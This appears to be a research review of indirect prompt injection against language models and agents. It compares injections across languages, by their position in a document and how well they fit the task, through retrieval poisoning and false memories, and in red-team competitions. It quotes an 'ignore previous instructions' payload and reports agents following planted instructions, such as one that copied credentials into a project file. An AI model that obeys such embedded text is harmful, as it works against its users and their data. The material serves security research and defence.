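When a Hungarian supplier sends a Hungarian customer a report containing an injected instruction, the report, the instruction and the customer's request to the model will normally all be in Hungarian. That may be the usual situation outside English-speaking countries, but researchers have hardly studied it. The closest experiment, in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (Madhusudhanan, 2026), was very small and switched whole prompts between languages.

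Sometimes only the user's request is in another language. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated users' requests to agents and left the documents and tools in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, also translated only the request, to test whether this changes the verdicts of guards (separate models that approve or block an agent's tool calls). An attacker doesn't control the user's language, but can target users who write in a particular language.

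### Why translation could help or hurt an attack

Developers do most of their safety training in English. If a model has learned from English examples to disregard instructions in tool output, that training may carry over poorly to Hungarian, in which case the translated request for "heron" would succeed more often than the original. But most instruction training is in English too, so a model may misread a Hungarian instruction or follow it less reliably, no matter who gives it. That would make the translated request succeed less often.

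Both effects are plausible, and their relative strength could vary by language and model. An attacker would do best with a language in which the model performs well but was trained on few attacks.

An experiment can separate the two effects by also giving the model the translated instruction as a direct user request, much as Liu and colleagues did in English. If the model obeys the user but ignores the document, it is resisting the injection. If it ignores both, it probably hasn't understood the instruction. Neither Theocharopoulos and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues report this control, so a low rate in their results could reflect either resistance or a failure to understand.

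### Why the jailbreaks of 2023 don't settle the question

The expectation that translation helps attackers comes largely from research on jailbreaks. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text. Jailbreak rates in other languages also varied with how well resourced each language was, according to Demirkiran and Ernstberger's summary.

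More recent results are less uniform. In *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), simulated users pressed agents for illicit help over several turns in seven languages, and the choice of language had a limited effect. Urdu and Telugu, the lowest-resource languages in the set, ranked among the two most harmful languages only once across three models. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested commercial chatbots in four African languages, partly with the help of native speakers. They concluded that translation quality is the critical factor in whether such a jailbreak works.

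These findings don't transfer directly to injection. Limited refusal training doesn't help an attacker whose request, like the one for "heron", is harmless. In a jailbreak, the foreign-language text comes from the user, so the model is right to treat it as an instruction, and the only question is whether it will refuse because of the content. An injection works only if the model first treats the injected text as an instruction, and that text competes with the user's request. Limited safety training in Swahili could make a model willing to answer a dangerous question in Swahili without making it more likely to obey a Swahili sentence in an English report.

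A clumsy translation also costs the supplier more than it costs a jailbreaker, who can rephrase after a bad answer.

### Hidden instructions in conference papers

Theocharopoulos and colleagues took 484 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and made four altered copies of each. They added a sentence in white text to the bottom of each copy's first page, with instructions for the model to ignore its previous instructions, reject the paper and give it a low score. One copy had the sentence in English, and the other three had machine translations into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Llama 3, an open-weight model, read the first 6,000 characters of the extracted text and returned a score out of ten and one of six decisions, from strong reject to strong accept. The table compares the model's review of each altered copy with its review of the original.

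| Language of the instruction | Average change in score | Harsher decision | From accept to any lower decision | From accept to strong reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

The paper's discussion describes the first of the two acceptance columns as a share of the papers that the model originally rated acceptable, but the formula divides by all 484 papers. The formula fits the other figures better, because the English instruction made 99 per cent of decisions harsher and lowered scores by six points on average, which would be very unlikely if half of the acceptances had remained. The model therefore seems to have accepted only a little over half of the original papers, and the English, Japanese and Chinese instructions each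 overturned nearly all of those acceptances.

An attacker who only wants to keep a rival's paper out does about as well in Chinese as in English, but one who needs a strong reject succeeds less than half as often in Chinese. The Chinese instruction evidently still conveyed that the model should reject the paper, but the model's rejections were less forceful. Machine translation may have contributed by softening the wording, and the paper reports no check of the translations.

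The Arabic result is harder to interpret. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic, but the sentence may not have reached the model intact. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape according to their neighbours, so software that extracts text from PDFs can reverse or garble it. The team doesn't report checking the extracted sentence. Something did reach the model, because the Arabic copies changed 37 per cent of outcomes even though the team had turned off random variation in the model's output. But only about half of those changes made the decision harsher, so they look more like the effect of stray characters than of the model following the instruction. The team could have tested this quickly by asking the model to translate the extracted sentence.

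The study used one model, one instruction and one position on the page. Because the instruction also included an order to ignore earlier instructions, the results don't show how well a plain request, such as the one for "heron", would work in the same languages.

### Eight languages in search passages

Vo and colleagues covered more languages and avoided the PDF problem by using short text passages. Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, graded how well each passage answered a query, and the injected instruction was meant to raise the grade. A false positive is a passage that the model graded as more relevant than human assessors did. Models also make this mistake without an attack, so the effect of an instruction is the increase over the no-attack rate in the first row.

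| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B false positives | Qwen3-32B false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |

(The paper's text gives lower baselines of 19 and 23 per cent, which would make each increase about three points larger.)

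GPT-OSS followed the English instruction often, the Russian one sometimes, and the others hardly at all, so translating the English instruction nearly always weakened the attack. On Qwen3, however, the Russian instruction worked better than the English one, Vietnamese matched English, and Hebrew and Arabic came close. Swahili and Irish, which have much less training text than English or Russian, were among the weakest languages on both models. That fits the idea that models follow instructions less well in languages they are less proficient in.

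An Arabic instruction nearly doubled Qwen3's false positives, so Arabic isn't inherently a poor choice for an attacker. But it barely affected GPT-OSS, so Llama 3, in the test on conference papers, may have been another model on which Arabic instructions have little effect.

In a second experiment, the attacker's text contained no instruction, only the words of the query translated into each language. The choice of language made little difference, with false positives ranging from 25 to 31 per cent on GPT-OSS and from 30 to 38 per cent on Qwen3. The models could apparently connect a foreign phrase with an English query even in languages whose instructions they ignored. This again suggests that translation mainly weakens instruction following, although the inserted words also had a smaller effect to begin with, so there was less room for languages to differ.

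This study and the one on conference papers both used models that return a grade, so neither shows whether an agent with tools would carry out an injected instruction written in another language.

### English instructions in foreign documents

Pulipaka and colleagues studied assistants with persistent memory, which store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. The attacker puts text in a document to try to make the assistant store something false, for example that the user prefers a certain brand. Once the assistant has stored the false memory, the attack no longer needs the document.

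The researchers compared two ways of writing that text. The simpler one puts the false fact in an invented user review at the end of the document. The other came from an automated search in which one model proposed wordings, a second tried to explain why they had failed, and the first revised them. The search produced a reusable note, written as if by the user, requesting that the assistant save a given fact.

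To test the attacks outside English, the team collected 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages. Of these, 188 are BBC news articles and 12 are Wikipedia pages. The attack text stayed in English. Half of the languages count as low-resource under a grouping taken from research on summarising news. That grouping treats Korean as low-resource but not Swahili, so it is a poor guide to how much text in each language a model was trained on. The published rates are averages over all 20 languages.

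The table compares these rates with those for 500 English documents. In both cases the assistant had a tool for saving memories and no defence.

| Model | Invented review: foreign documents | Invented review: English documents | Optimised note: foreign documents | Optimised note: English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
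| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 62.4% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.5% | 62.8% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.0% | 79.0% | 95.5% | 96.2% |

The 500 English documents carried false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. Another 200 carried memories meant to steer an agent's later actions. These were harder to plant, and the optimised note succeeded on only 6.5 per cent of them with Sonnet. The success rate with Sonnet on the foreign-language documents is 66 per cent, so the set of 500 is the closer comparison.

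On most models, the language of the document made almost no difference. Rates near 0 or 100 per cent are weak evidence of this, because they had little room to move in one direction. The results for Sonnet with the optimised note and Gemini with either attack are more informative, because those rates had room to rise or fall but changed by less than two points.

Kimi is the exception. Its rate on foreign-language documents fell by 7.5 points with the optimised note and rose by 10.7 with the invented review. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce, but a general effect of foreign-language text should move both rates in the same direction. The type of document may be responsible, because the English set also includes computer code, patents, court cases and emails, while the foreign-language set is nearly all news. A set of English BBC articles would have made a cleaner comparison.

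Here the injected note and the system prompt are in the same language, and the document is in a different one. If models identify the speaker partly by how the text reads, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found, an English note might look more like the user's words after a Burmese article than after an English one. Sonnet's and Gemini's results left room for such an effect, but none appeared.

The wording of the note and the software around the model mattered far more. In English documents, a direct request to save the fact worked on GPT-5.4 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for a brief, low-key version. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models normally ran with a system prompt, memory tool and document format imitating their own developers' products, while Kimi and DeepSeek ran with a neutral version adapted from the ChatGPT-style prompt. When GPT-5.5 was moved from the ChatGPT-style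 arrangement to the Claude-style one, the success rate fell from 97 to 3 per cent. The differences between models in the table are therefore partly differences between these arrangements.

### What an injection rate measures

The figures for this attack are injection rates, the share of attempts in which the assistant stores a memory that means what the attacker intended, as judged by another language model. At that point the assistant has obeyed the injected instruction, but the memory has not yet affected the user.

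For the attack to do harm, the assistant must later retrieve the false memory and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured both steps with memories from the English set. When a later request was on a related subject, a separate memory manager retrieved the false memory 90 to 98 per cent of the time, and the model then acted on it in 42 to 89 per cent of cases. When the subject was unrelated, the manager retrieved the memory 3 to 18 per cent of the time.

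For related requests, the success rate across all the steps combined is 41 to 74 per cent for memories about the user and 3 to 66 per cent for memories meant to steer an agent's actions. The team didn't publish equivalent figures for the foreign documents. GPT-5.5's 99.5 per cent therefore measures how often the assistant stored the false memory, not how often a user would have come to harm.

### The same defences on foreign documents

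The team tested four defences on the foreign set, all of which change the prompt. The simplest adds a directive to the system prompt telling the model not to form memories because of text in outside content. The second uses an automatic optimiser to refine that directive against attacks. The third wraps every document in markers that label it as untrusted and adds a strict reminder. The fourth combines the simple directive with the markers.

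The refined directive worked best against the original optimised note. It cut the injection rate on foreign documents to zero on five models and to 7.5 per cent on Kimi, while the simple directive left GPT-5.4 at 98 per cent. The researchers then repeated their search with the defences in place so that the attack text could adapt. When the defence was markers, for example, the search produced text that imitates them. The table gives injection rates for this adaptive attack on foreign documents, with the rates for the 500 English documents in brackets.

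| Model | Simple directive | Refined directive | Markers | Simple directive and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% (93.2%) | 4.0% (2.6%) | 92.0% (84.0%) | 49.5% (26.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% (90.4%) | 4.5% (15.2%) | 1.0% (4.8%) | 0.5% (2.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% (6.6%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
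| Kimi K2.6 | 96.0% (98.8%) | 55.5% (64.6%) | 6.5% (3.2%) | 3.5% (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% (96.6%) | 17.0% (25.2%) | 68.5% (67.4%) | 54.0% (56.4%) |

Defences generally worked or failed in other languages on the same models as they had in English. The refined directive did somewhat better on non-English documents with GPT-5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek. The clearest deterioration was on GPT-5.4, where the injection rate against the combined defence rose from 26 to 50 per cent. The paper gives no explanation for this increase.

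All the attack text was in English, so none of these defences was tested against injected instructions in another language. A directive that reliably makes a model distrust an English note in a Nepali article could still fail when the note is in Nepali.

### When only the user writes in another language

*MAPS* is a set of four agent benchmarks that Hofman and colleagues translated into 11 languages, including German, Spanish, Hebrew and Hindi. One of the four is Agent Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues' collection of attacks on tool-using agents. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, and its tools and environment stayed in English. Attacks succeeded 32.7 per cent of the time when the user's request was in English and 47.3 per cent on average when it was in another language. With an older model, Qwen-2, the gap was 8.8 percentage points.

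One explanation is that agents understand a request less well when it isn't in English, so an injected instruction in English diverts them more easily. In another of the four benchmarks, which consists of everyday assistant tasks, accuracy without any attack fell from 47.4 per cent in English to 35.8 per cent in other languages.

Hofman and colleagues also translated the requests back into English before the agent saw them, which lowered the attack success rate to 40.4 per cent, about halfway back to the English figure. They take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. But the agent was reading English in this test, so the gap could equally come from wording that changed over two rounds of translation. When the agent decided for itself whether to translate, the rate was 43.3 per cent.

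It isn't clear how much of this applies to indirect injection. According to the description of the data, the team left the adversarial prompts unchanged, which would make this a test of English attacks against requests in other languages. But according to the discussion, direct translations of English jailbreak prompts were enough to make agents break their rules, which would mean the attacks were translated too. The results are good evidence that agents are easier to attack when their users don't write in English, but they don't include a success rate for text planted in a document.

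### When the whole exchange is in another language

There is little evidence on the case of the Hungarian supplier writing to a Hungarian customer. In Madhusudhanan's tests of Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, injected instructions succeeded in 5 of 16 cases in English, 1 of 16 in Tamil and 5 of 15 in Tanglish, a mixture of Tamil and English.

Those counts don't support a ranking of the languages. Even if the cases were independent, a gap as large as the one between English and Tamil would arise by chance about one time in six. They aren't independent, because they come from only eight scenarios, each run once with the model's visible reasoning on and once with it off. The choice of scenario also mattered a great deal. Turning reasoning on appeared to reduce successful attacks in the first four scenarios but not in the next four.

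Larger benchmarks have not filled the gap in testing languages other than English. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against agents, has tasks, attacks and grading instructions only in English, and lists robustness across languages as untested. Attackers in competitions, however, have used multilingual text as one of their strategies.

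## Instructions buried among legitimate content

A supplier who wants to bury the request for "heron" can vary the volume of text around it, its position, and how well its wording fits the report. The report can run to two pages or two hundred. The request can appear at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Its wording can range from an order addressed to AI systems to a routine remark about how summaries of the report should look. Volume, position and fit are separate variables, but they tend to vary together in real documents, and many experiments also change them together.

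### How much text surrounds the instruction

Adding text to a report helps the supplier only if it hides the request from whoever inspects the report beforehand more than from the agent that summarises it. A person will probably notice an odd sentence about a heron in two pages but miss it in 200, and a detector that examines only part of a long file may miss it too. But each added page of delivery figures can also weaken the request's influence on the summary, and some software cuts long files short before passing them to the model. In Theocharopoulos and colleagues' test on conference papers, the model received only the first 6,000 characters, so an instruction on page five would never have reached it.

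The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026) tested seven language models as inspectors by asking each to classify 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half of the scripts were used for phishing. The table shows how often the models recognised the scripts with no text added to influence the verdict.

| File size | Scripts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
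| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% |

Cloudflare attributes the low rate for large files partly to dilution. It reports that models missed malicious code surrounded by thousands of lines of ordinary software libraries, even when the whole script fitted into the model's context. The table isn't enough to confirm this. The models' limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB of text, and the team shortened 47 scripts to fit. Any script over 3 MB exceeded the highest limit, so every model judged a shortened version, possibly without the malicious part. The size groups also contain different scripts. A cleaner test would add increasing amounts of library code to one short script and keep all of it within the model's limit.

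The models in this test were checking programs for malicious code, so the test did not directly measure whether an agent obeys an instruction in a large file. If agents overlook such instructions as often as the models overlook malicious code, a longer report does not help the supplier. Length helps the supplier most when the agent can read more of a file than the detector can. For example, if a detector reads only the first 376 KB and the agent has room for 2.8 MB, the agent could still read an unchecked instruction near the end.

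### Where the instruction stands

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested how the position of an injected instruction affects its success. Their benchmark, BIPIA, covers five uses of a language model, such as answering questions about emails and summarising news articles. The team inserted each instruction at the beginning, middle and end of the same content, so only the position changed. On the four models for which they published the comparison, instructions succeeded most often at the end, less often at the beginning and least often in the middle. On the models of 2023, a supplier who hid a request in the middle of a report therefore made it harder to notice but also less likely to work.

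Yi and colleagues suggest that models learn this bias in training, where most examples may have the instruction at the end. Another of their results fits this explanation. Averaged over 25 models, attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the user wanted a summary of an article, compared with 6 to 8 per cent when the user had a question about an email, a web page or a table. The user's question came at the end of the prompt, whereas nothing from the user followed the article in the summary task. Content length doesn't explain the difference, because the web pages were longer on average than the articles.

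An injected instruction's success may therefore depend less on its position in the document than on whether the model reads another instruction afterwards. *TopicAttack* found that repeating the user's request after the document weakens most attacks, which is consistent with this. But summarising and answering questions differ in other ways too, and BIPIA didn't test summaries with the request moved to the end.

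In *TopicAttack*'s tests, injected instructions were still less effective away from the end of the document on at least one newer model, GPT-4.1, but a gradual change of topic before the instruction removed nearly all of the difference. The effect of position therefore depends on the surrounding text, and a single figure for "the effect of the middle" would be misleading.

When the target is an agent, an injected instruction has a position in a series of tool calls as well as within the content. To study attacks in such a series, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a simulated workplace with 97 user tasks across four settings (office work, team messaging, travel booking and banking). Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 test cases, and the benchmark has since grown to more than 900. Placeholders mark where an outsider could plausibly write something,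 such as the body of an email. Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so researchers can put the injected text in content that the agent will need. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the text sits within realistic content rather than simply coming after a tool's response.

A program decides whether an attack worked by checking the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injected instruction might hijack it too. Their attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents of the time. The main attack was an instruction to do the attacker's task before the user's. Under attack, the share of users' tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models. These rates average over many positions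 of the injected instruction, and the position changes along with the task.

The more recent *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) also compares text inside a document with text at the end. The researchers had five models turn industrial documents into standard forms, such as shipping manifests into customs classifications. They hid an instruction at a random point in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 attacks, the hidden instructions succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time and the appended ones 73.2 per cent. The appended text was later in the prompt, but it was also outside the document, where a model has more reason to treat it as the user's own words. A third condition, with the instruction at the end of the document, would have separated the two effects.

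The averages also depend heavily on the choice of models. Three of the five were small open-weight models, on which attacks succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time. The rate was 56 per cent on GPT-4o and 11 per cent on a Claude Sonnet model, for which the paper gives two different version numbers.

### How well the request fits the task

The supplier can make the request for "heron" look more natural without moving it. He might write that Heron is the name of the company's delivery programme and that summaries should mention it. The request would then look like part of the job the manager has given the agent.

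In an early study, Yi and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded more often when they were related to the user's task, especially on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They offer two explanations: the model may attend more to text relevant to its task, and a related instruction may not conflict with what the user wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing somebody an authentication code.

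In the tests by Watson and colleagues, the kind of request seemed to matter more than the type of document the model had to produce. On GPT-4o, instructions to replace true information with false information succeeded 100 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for instructions to disregard part of the original request. On Claude Sonnet, the rates were 45 and 0 per cent. The researchers think a false correction looks like a normal request, since users often tell a model that a detail is wrong and needs changing.

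That explanation is plausible, but the comparison reflects the model's trust in the document as well as its obedience. A model has to trust a supplier's document to fill in a form from it. If the document includes a correction to an earlier figure, the user may want the model to use it. The supplier could also have put the false figure in the table to begin with, and the model would have copied it without any injected instruction.

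Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, varied fit more systematically. They tested two browser agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, in a simulated online shop, running each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could write only what customers and sellers normally can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The benchmark, StakeBench, has 264 cases, and running each case three times on each of the four combinations of agent and model gave 3,168 simulated attacks. About 60 per cent were indirect injections, and the rest altered the user's own request.

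On NanoBrowser, indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7 per cent of runs with GPT-5 and 68.6 per cent with Gemini. On BrowserUse, the rates were about 53 and 54 per cent, less than one percentage point apart. A model's resistance in one agent therefore does not reliably predict its resistance in another.

The researchers tested how the closeness of the attacker's goal to the user's affects an attack. They compared three versions. In the first, the attacker tried to make the agent buy a particular product of the kind the user wanted. In the second, the product was of a different kind, and in the third, the attacker wanted something other than a purchase. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded and, separately, whether it seriously disrupted the user's task.

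| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a product of the same kind | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Buy a product of another kind | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

The first two rows make the cleaner comparison because the requested action is the same in both. Changing the kind of product cut the success rate by more than half on both agents. The third row also changes the action, and the new action may be harder to carry out or look more suspicious.

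Even the first two rows may overstate the effect of the injected instruction. A shopper's agent is supposed to read reviews, and a review that praises a suitable product may persuade it without any instruction. The researchers compared attacked runs with clean ones to check for disruption and erratic behaviour. To isolate the instruction's effect, they would also need to know how often the agent bought the promoted product when the review only praised it.

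A close fit also makes an attack harder for the user to notice. In most runs with a product of the same kind, the agent followed the attacker and still did roughly what the user had asked. Across the benchmark, attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in under 20 per cent of runs. Attacks aimed at sellers, such as those meant to distort ratings, succeeded somewhat more often and disrupted the user's task in 35 to 39 per cent of runs.

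The content next to an injected instruction can also support or contradict it. Wang and colleagues kept a malicious negative review unchanged and gave it either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. The high rating reduced the attack's success rate from 55.6 to 19.4 per cent with GPT-5, which seems to use such cues, but with Gemini it stayed at 86.1 per cent. This offers little protection in practice, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating and has no reason to make the two disagree.

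### Instructions in the files of a coding agent

*INFUSE* tests injected instructions in software projects rather than shops. An agent working on a project reads many kinds of content during one job, and the instructions can appear in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives or command output. The benchmark consists of 40 tasks and 56 attacks, all written by hand. Across 19 models and 26,220 attempts without added defences, the average success rate was 19.6 per cent as judged by a language model, and 15.4 per cent as measured by a program that looked for concrete traces of the attack.

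The benchmark's software records which surface carried each instruction, but the paper reports success rates only by model, task and kind of harm. Its results also can't show how position affects success. Of the 56 attacks, 50 put the instruction at the end of the content, five put it at the beginning, one replaced the content with it, and none put it in the middle.

*INFUSE* is more informative about fit. Success rates ranged from 4.6 per cent on an image-processing task to 51.6 per cent on a task that involved writing technical documentation. The researchers examined five tasks chosen for their high rates. All five required the agent to explore files before acting, and the injected instructions were plausible in that setting. The researchers didn't examine a matching group with low rates, so they don't claim that these features caused the difference.

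A model may follow an injected instruction that looks like a plausible step in its task. In one run, GPT-4o mini was asked to remove insecure cryptography from a project, and the output of its first command included a false notice that a security audit required a check of stored credentials first. The model copied the credentials into a project file and then returned to its task. GPT-5 also often treated injected instructions as prerequisites. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs.

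Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short. An agent that stops early may never carry out an instruction it would otherwise have followed, so the low rate is not good evidence of resistance.

The researchers also took combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple agent and reran them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4 per cent) succeeded again, with rates from 9 to 36 per cent depending on the model and the agent. The simple agent could only issue shell commands, whereas the commercial ones give the model structured tools.

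Part of that drop may come from how the researchers chose the cases. They selected attacks that the judge had marked as successful, and some of those verdicts were probably wrong. In a sample checked by people, which deliberately included many disputed cases, about 29 per cent of the runs the judge had marked as successful attacks had not actually succeeded. An attack wrongly marked as successful would look like one that no longer works in the new software. The paper also gives no success rate for rerunning the same cases in the original agent, which would show how many successes were repeatable. The difference between agents is probably real, but smaller than a fall from 100 to 22 per cent suggests.

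### Whether the agent reaches the instruction

An injected instruction has no effect until the agent reaches it. Wang and colleagues showed this by starting BrowserUse at different points in the same shopping task. The attack succeeded in 70.8 per cent of runs that began at the shop's home page and 97.2 per cent of runs that began at the injected instruction. The recorded runs suggest that the agent had often failed before it reached the instruction, for reasons unrelated to the attack. If it was equally likely to comply in both cases once it reached the instruction, it did so in about 73 per cent of runs from the home page (0.708 / 0.972). A more competent shopping agent would reach the instruction more often, so it could show a higher attack success rate without being more likely to comply with the instructions it reaches.

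Many assistants add a further obstacle. An assistant with access to thousands of files can't put them all into the model's context, so it searches them first. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software compares the list for the user's question with the list for every file and passes only the closest matches, often five, to the language model. The injected document has to be among them. Overall success is therefore a product of two probabilities:

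P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(complied, once retrieved)

Suppose the manager asks which suppliers have been delivering late, without naming a file. If the search returns the supplier's report for 30 per cent of such questions, and the model adds "heron" to 40 per cent of its answers when the report is returned, the overall success rate is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent. An experiment that places the report directly in the model's context would measure 40 per cent.

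Burying an instruction can make the search more likely to return the document but the model less likely to comply. Suppose the supplier adds several pages about late deliveries. The report now matches the question better, so the search returns it 60 per cent of the time, but the request is less prominent and the model complies in only 25 per cent of those cases. The overall success rate rises to 15 per cent. An experiment without a search step would show only the fall in compliance from 40 to 25 per cent, so the buried version would look like the weaker attack.

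In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured both steps. They first added malicious texts to 11 standard collections ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. None of the unmodified texts ranked among the five best matches for an ordinary question. After they added about ten words or word fragments chosen by an automated search, the texts appeared in the top five almost every time on most collections.

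Whether the attack got through depended on how closely the best legitimate documents matched the question, because the malicious text had to outrank the fifth-best one. In one large collection of web passages, that document's similarity score (out of a maximum of 1) was 0.75 on average when the attack got through and up to 0.82 when it didn't. The size of a collection made no visible difference.

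When a supplier buries an instruction in a document, the legitimate content may be what gets it in front of the model. A genuine report on deliveries with one added sentence would still be mostly about deliveries, so a search on that subject could return it. The unprepared texts that were never retrieved contained only an instruction and nothing relevant to the question, so that finding is limited evidence about burying. Chang, Bao and colleagues found that emails from an earlier attack, which placed a general company introduction before the instruction, were also practically never retrieved, but a general introduction doesn't match a specific question either.

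The team then tested complete attacks on an assistant that searched real emails from the former energy company Enron. The table shows results for GPT-4o when a single malicious email contained instructions to send out a phishing link. Each rate comes from ten questions, each run five times.

| Malicious email | Retrieved | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone, placed directly in the context | – | 77% |
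| User's question, then the instruction | 56% | 38% |
| Optimised words, then the instruction | 100% | 66% |
| Optimised words, the user's question, then the instruction | 100% | 84% |

In the second row, the email was retrieved 56 per cent of the time and the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time, so the model complied in about 68 per cent of the cases where the email was retrieved. That is close to the 77 per cent measured without a search, so most of the loss came from retrieval. In the last two rows, both emails were always retrieved, but the attack succeeded more often when the email also contained the user's question. Repeating the question may have made the instruction look more relevant to the task, but the rates varied considerably between runs, so the difference could be partly chance.

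Retrieving a malicious email doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. When the email instead asked the assistant to run a harmful program, GPT-4o complied in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases, even though the search always returned the email. In a system of several agents, the same model ran the program in up to 80 per cent of cases. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest this is because the agent that ran code received the request from another agent and never saw the email. They had also adapted the email's wording for this system, so the increase can't be attributed to the arrangement of agents alone.

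The near-perfect retrieval rates depend on the attacker knowing roughly what the user will ask. Rephrasing the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, but the attacker would need a different email for a question on a different subject. The attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. Text prepared for one small open model was retrieved only 10 per cent of the time when the system used an OpenAI model. The tests covered only embedding-similarity search, without the keyword matching or second ranking step that some systems add.

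## What human and automated attackers choose, and how often it works

In most of the experiments on false completion signals, other languages and burying, researchers wrote the attacks beforehand and ran them unchanged. Real attackers pick their own wording, combine techniques and drop whatever fails. Two public competitions and two studies of automated attackers show which techniques people and programs choose. Their success rates are harder to interpret than those from the experiments, because the attackers changed many things at once.

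### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the body of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

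Dziemian and colleagues gave participants one fixed spot in one piece of content, and the agent had a single turn to act. But participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew the exact action they had to cause. A supplier who plants a sentence in a report normally doesn't know what the manager will ask or which tools her agent has. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

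In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and a language model judged that its final reply showed no sign of the attack. The second requirement widens the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5 per cent, which is 17 times the lowest, 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But when Gemini took the harmful action, its reply passed about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for Opus. Gemini must therefore have taken the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and Opus in about 2 per cent, a ratio of roughly eight. This smaller ratio is more relevant to a company that worries about the action itself, whether or not anyone notices.

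Attacks succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time on agents that call tools, 3.1 per cent on agents that operate a screen and 2.5 per cent on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the real transcripts look more like the data in the models' safety training. If so, the higher rate for tool use may be partly due to how artificial those scenarios were.

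More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a test of difficult science questions was −0.31, which chance could easily produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi.

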